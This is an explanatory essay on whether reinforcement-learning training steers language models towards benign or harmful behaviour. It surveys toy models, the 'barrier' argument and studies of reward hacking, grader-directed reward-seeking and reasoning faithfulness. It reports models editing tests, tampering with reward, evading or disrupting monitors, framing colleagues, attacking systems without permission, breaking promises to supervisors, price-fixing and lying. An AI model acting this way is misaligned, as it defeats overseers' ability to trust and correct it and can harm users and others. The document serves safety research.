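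Marks and colleagues are less sure what will happen to the bias towards reuse. It might fade if developers train models on work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. But each generation of AI assistants adds text about AI assistants to the training data, which could give later models a more detailed character to reuse. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find the persona model any worse at predicting behaviour. They think it could remain as useful as it has been or become much less useful.

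### What would make a bias benign

A bias towards simple, nearby or humanlike solutions leads to good behaviour only if the solution it favours is good. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the training data didn't distinguish going to the coin from going right, and the policy learned the simpler solution of going right. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post points out that placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem.

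A bias towards simplicity favours benign behaviour only if the simplest policy that earns full reward is the one the designers want. This assumption seems reasonable for a model trained on addition, where every training answer is correct. It is much less safe for a coding assistant rewarded for passing tests, because "make the tests pass" is about as simple as "make the program work" and earns at least as much reward.

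Ruling out scheming would not be enough either. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that even a very thorough search would not lead the system to hack its own server or blackmail the hospital. It would be more likely to pick a plan that exploits the classifier, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating. Patients would then go without surgery even though the system was not scheming.

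A bias towards nearby solutions favours benign ones only if the starting model already behaves well wherever the reward makes no difference, and the reward doesn't favour harmful behaviour within reach of training. Training on human text makes the first condition likely in many everyday situations, because most people in most texts don't set out to harm anyone. It is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave with unusual powers or under strong pressure to succeed, because ordinary text covers those situations poorly.

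Reusing human characters also helps only if the character that best fits the training examples is a good one. Marks and colleagues do not assume that it will be. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which they hope will make it easier to detect. In one simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as a ruthless human manager might have done.

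Developers can influence which characters are available to a model. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, and they cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that models that saw more accounts of well-behaved AI in pretraining behaved better after post-training, while those that saw more accounts of badly behaved AI behaved worse.

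## Whether small improvements can lead to harmful behaviour

Editing a test takes little skill and can raise reward from the first attempt. Deceiving a careful supervisor takes much more skill, and a model that tries it too early will probably lose reward. Because gradient descent follows the slope at its current position, some optimists argue that training will steer the model away from deception while it is still bad at it, so the model will never reach the point where deception raises reward.

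### The barrier argument

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* gives the pessimistic case. Human overseers have blind spots, so Cotra expects a capable model could earn more reward by looking good to them than by being honest. In the essay's *Appendices*, on Cold Takes, Cotra predicts that training ever more powerful systems this way would eventually lead to an AI takeover, even if developers test for unintended behaviour and change the training to remove it. Cotra thinks people could still avoid this by changing strategy.

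One reply is that gradient descent may have no route to such a policy:

1. Gradient descent follows a nearly continuous path through the possible weights.
2. A model's abilities change continuously along that path, so a skilled manipulator must first have been a clumsy one that could fool careless supervisors but not careful ones.
3. Developers can make clumsy manipulation earn less than no manipulation at all, for example by bringing in careful supervisors at random or by setting traps that tempt the model to misbehave where they can observe it.
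4. Training will then move away from manipulation before the model becomes good at it, even if skilled manipulation would earn the highest reward of all.

Suppose manipulation adds 0.2 to the reward when it works and costs 1 when a supervisor notices. If it works with probability s, the average gain from an attempt is

0.2s − (1 − s) = 1.2s − 1.

The expected gain from an attempt is negative until the success rate, s, passes 83%. A model that succeeds half the time loses an average of 0.4 per attempt, so training makes it attempt less often. It would gain 0.14 per attempt if it succeeded 95% of the time, but the gradient at 50% contains no information about that.

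Unlike a trust region, a barrier of this kind could hold however long training ran. But it depends on developers penalising manipulation. If they cut the reward by only 0.1 when they notice manipulation, manipulation increases expected reward once it succeeds 33% of the time, and if nobody checks, it does so from the start.

### Ways around the barrier

Behaviour can change continuously with a model's weights and still change very steeply. If a program always takes whichever of two plans a network scores higher, a tiny update can reverse the choice when the scores are almost equal. A system with a memory can also become more skilled between updates, without any change to its weights, by learning from its notes or from a long conversation. Steepness weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because it would still be surprising if one gradient step turned a clumsy manipulator into an expert.

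The more serious objection is that a model can acquire the skill without practising manipulation. Predicting how people will react, explaining things persuasively and knowing how training works all help with honest tasks, such as correcting a misunderstanding about science. In the example, s could rise from 50% to 95% through honest work alone. The model's first attempt at manipulation would then already increase reward on average, and the model would never have made the clumsy attempts that the penalty was meant to discourage.

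This objection holds only if something triggers the first attempt. A model that plans how to get reward could consider deception, judge it too risky, and change its mind once it became more skilled. Developers would have a warning if they could detect the earlier stage, when the model rejects deception only because it might fail. A model that doesn't aim at reward would have to stumble on manipulation by chance, and the penalty could keep such attempts very rare.

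The argument also starts from a random network, which can't manipulate anyone, whereas a pretrained language model can already write a persuasive lie because human text contains many of them. Much of the clumsy stage may therefore be over before reinforcement learning begins.

Training might also get past the barrier through a series of small misdeeds, each of which is rewarded. Betley (2026), in *RL creates split personas*, argues that rewarding slightly bad behaviour makes other bad behaviour in similar contexts more likely, and that this effect can reinforce itself. A model that would never attempt a blatant hack at the outset could come to do so after being rewarded for milder ones. Betley is less confident in this than in the essay's main claim, but emergent misalignment supports the first step of the argument, since training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave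 badly more broadly, even when it changes only a rank-1 adapter. Anthropic studied this kind of escalation earlier in a controlled setting and reported that specification gaming can in principle develop into more concerning behaviour.

### When the starting model leans the wrong way

The barrier argument applies only if the model starts training on the safe side of the barrier. If the model already has a bad disposition that doesn't reduce its reward, locality can also preserve that disposition.

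Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrates this with a toy model in which each of three actions has its own score θ. For an action with probability π and reward r, the slope of the average reward V is

∂V/∂θ = π(r − V).

So, as with the two correct answers that started at 30% and 10%, whichever of two equally rewarded actions starts ahead pulls further ahead.

Geodesic applies the same equation to motives. Suppose a model begins each task in one of three states. In 90% of attempts it is ineffective and fails. In 6% it is motivated to score highly, and in 4% to help the user. Both motives lead to success in training, so they earn the same reward of 1. Training on the exact gradient until 99% of attempts succeed brings the score-seeking motive to about 91% of attempts and the helpful one to about 8%. If the two motives' starting shares are swapped, the reward is the same at every step,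 but the helpful motive ends at about 91%. A developer who watched only the reward could not tell these runs apart, although the resulting models might behave very differently when helping the user conflicts with scoring highly.

When the harmful action earns more reward, starting with a well-behaved policy only delays the harmful behaviour. In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can solve 80% of tasks properly, while a hack always works. The table applies the equation, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, to a policy that attempts every task properly when it does not hack.

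| Starting rate of hacking | Updates until hacking reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33 |
| 1% | 270 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 |

If the hack is ten times rarer at the start, training takes roughly ten times as many updates to reach it. Real training works from samples, so chance also affects the timing, and some of Geodesic's simulated runs reached the hack early because it happened to appear in the first few batches. Methods that rescale rewards or gradients would also change the timing. Geodesic stresses that the toy model does not prove that language models behave this way.

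### Three experiments with reward hacking

Several teams have deliberately trained language models in environments that reward cheating. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward-hack in the company's training environments also showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this directly, because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open-weight models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

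The researchers used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The models worked on programming problems in an environment with three loopholes that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. In one setting, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and instructed the model not to use them. In the other, they left the loopholes out of the prompt but first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way with the loopholes closed.

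When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit them under most settings of the KL penalty (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02). In a wider test on the larger Olmo model, a weaker penalty helped it learn to hack faster. When the models knew about the loopholes only from documents they had been trained on, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents had hacked very rarely when the prompt gave no hints, and the original models never had, so a very low starting rate was sometimes enough for a model to learn to hack.

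Golechha and colleagues then ran six tests of misalignment. A strict judge counted only clearly malicious or self-interested answers as misaligned, and treated confusion and gibberish as harmless. The table shows the average over all six tests and the results of two of them, which measured how often the model framed a colleague and how often it disrupted a monitoring system. Neither the prompted runs shown nor the document runs had a KL penalty.

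| Run | Average | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

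The rates behind these averages varied widely between tests and between runs. On the open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, none of these models gave misaligned answers more than 3.5% of the time. On the colleague test, two runs that differed only in random seed had rates of 65% and 39%.

Reward hacking does not explain all of the misalignment. For the larger Olmo model in the document setting, average misalignment was significantly higher than in the comparison model that could not hack. The evidence is weaker for the smaller Olmo model, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. Training on the documents alone raised average misalignment in the larger Olmo model and GPT-OSS 120B, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found with their model. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned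 to hack but became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking was consistent across their runs but the broader misalignment was not.

In a much larger test in 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from the company's own training programme that they knew could be hacked. The test was a proxy for what a real run might produce if developers made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security exercises, the trained model attacked systems it had no permission to access, sometimes after describing them as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in these exercises.

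The model appeared aligned, however, when no grader was evident and misconduct offered no reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Ordinary alignment tests revealed little of the problem. A commenter on Betley's essay describes a similar result from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which training Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of reward hacks made it strongly reward-seeking but not emergently misaligned.

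These experiments show that real training environments can lack a barrier. A hack raised the reward as soon as it worked, and the model never had to pass through a stage in which hacking lowered its reward. Because none of the experiments included a barrier, they do not refute the barrier argument. They do expose a gap in it, since it depends on the premise that training has to reward each stage on the way to serious misconduct. In Anthropic's test, training rewarded hacks within its own environments, and the model generalised from these to more severe actions.

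### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

A model can cheat out of habit or because it is trying to satisfy the grader that scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these two causes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

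The method changes that belief and measures what happens. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents imply that the grader rewards a feature f, such as a particular style of code, while the users or the developer prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If R is how often a model shows the feature, the gap is

R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f).

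A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. Without the opposing preference, the result would be ambiguous, because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers use documents instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a statement there or recognise it as a test.

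To check the method, they trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. They also measured a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, and its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a much smaller increase for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

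The most relevant results come from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
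|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents, and the early one also broke it far more than 40% of the time. The clear change between the two checkpoints was in how much the model's honesty depended on the grader. The late model could look almost perfectly honest as long as it believed that honesty earned the reward.

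Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's style preferences also trended upwards during the run, though more on some than others. When the researchers set users, leadership and an invented EU law against one another, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to every authority. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly reports that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on.

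This is some of the best evidence that small updates can add up to a change that matters, because the researchers measured the change at several points within a single run. But these checkpoints did not go through the safety training that the released o3 did. The gap also shows only whom a model follows when the grader and someone else disagree, not how much it cares about reward in absolute terms. Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since a model may think about graders in coding and about the user's satisfaction in ordinary conversation.

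This kind of reward-seeking is a problem for the barrier argument, which relies on developers penalising early signs of manipulation. A model that aims at reward may respond to the penalty by learning where the grader checks. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* makes the more general point that safety training may change such a model's beliefs about graders without changing its values.

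### Large drift in some contexts and little in others

A model that cheats when it has a grader to satisfy and otherwise behaves well can support both the optimists' and the sceptics' views. Betley's essay offers an explanation for this behaviour. It accepts the persona selection model, which holds that later training strengthens one character, the Assistant, but adds that long reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in each context. A persona includes beliefs, such as "I am in a simulation", as well as values.

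When a hack earns a reward, training strengthens both a general tendency to hack and a narrower tendency to hack in similar situations. Penalties for hacking in other environments cancel much of the general increase but leave much of the narrower one in place.

Suppose a coding assistant edits tests 1% of the time in all tasks. The log-odds of an edit are the sum of a general term and a second term that applies only in complex coding tasks. Each rewarded edit in a complex task raises both terms by 0.01, and each penalised edit elsewhere lowers the general term by 0.01. After 500 updates of each kind, the general term has returned to its starting value and the second term has risen by 5. The assistant still edits tests 1% of the time in ordinary work, but it now does so 60% of the time in complex tasks.

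An average over all prompts would largely hide this change. The divergence from the starting model is about 2.1 nats on the complex tasks, but if those tasks make up 1% of the prompts developers measure, the average is only 0.02 nats.

Betley is quite confident that the framing makes sense but calls it far from proven, and the essay presents no new experiments. The framing fits Anthropic's deliberately trained reward-hacker well. It also fits results in which a model misbehaves only after a trigger, since it seems strained to say that the model then imagines a grader who likes that behaviour. Betley acknowledges that split personas do not explain why models talk more about graders as training continues. A commenter answers that reasoning about graders seems to earn more reward by the end of training, even on tasks where the model does nothing wrong. The two accounts are compatible, because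 a model could learn to please graders only in contexts that resemble its training.

If Betley is right, alignment training may never make a model robustly aligned while developers also train that model in environments that reward misconduct. The model could learn to behave well in the settings used for alignment training and badly in those that reward misconduct. Betley's example comes from an Anthropic report on incidents in which its models hacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Training would encourage this conclusion if it often rewarded hacking in realistic settings and never penalised a model for mistaking the real world for a test.

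Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning of this kind had become less common across its released models over time, and it suggests that better training environments are responsible. If so, more reinforcement learning need not make the problem worse, provided that developers improve what it rewards. Betley suspects instead that the newest model had received less reinforcement learning so far. Anthropic also reports that its tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

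How much good behaviour elsewhere should reassure us depends on where the bad contexts lie. Reward-seeking may be less dangerous than a long-term plan to gain power. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a model that cares only about the reward for its current actions generally shares no goal with its other copies, and that many such models would be satisfied with fairly little. The paper describes them as easier to defend against than schemers, but still predicts an enormous risk of losing control if they become vastly more capable than people.

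But the contexts in which these models changed most include long coding and security tasks, where a model has tools and can do real damage. The problem also occurs outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where unintended actions could earn high scores, five of them unrelated to coding. Every model exploited most of the settings at a non-negligible rate. Grok 4 did so most and Claude models least. In November 2026, Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because it raises their score.

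Optimists can fairly say that training has not made all of these models' behaviour alien. But the behaviour that stayed the same may matter least to a company that uses a model mainly as a coding agent.

### Whether written reasoning stays humanlike

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice a bad plan. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that under enough pressure from reinforcement learning, this reasoning becomes harder to read and a less faithful account of what the model does. If reinforcement learning only selected among human characters, the reasoning should still read like a person's. The essay offers no data on when these changes occur.

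At least some of the o3 checkpoints' reasoning remained readable and revealing. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of text mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so the text does not always reveal the motive. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

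Keeping the text close to the starting model's may even make it less informative. Golechha and colleagues compared runs without a KL penalty to runs with β = 0.02, in both sizes of Olmo. With the penalty, the models more often reasoned as though they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack, even though they had been instructed to make their reasoning match their output. The comparison covers only a few runs, and the researchers do not claim to have established the cause. But a penalty on token probabilities could plausibly have this effect, because a long passage of ordinary reasoning keeps the total divergence low, while the hack may take only a few lines.
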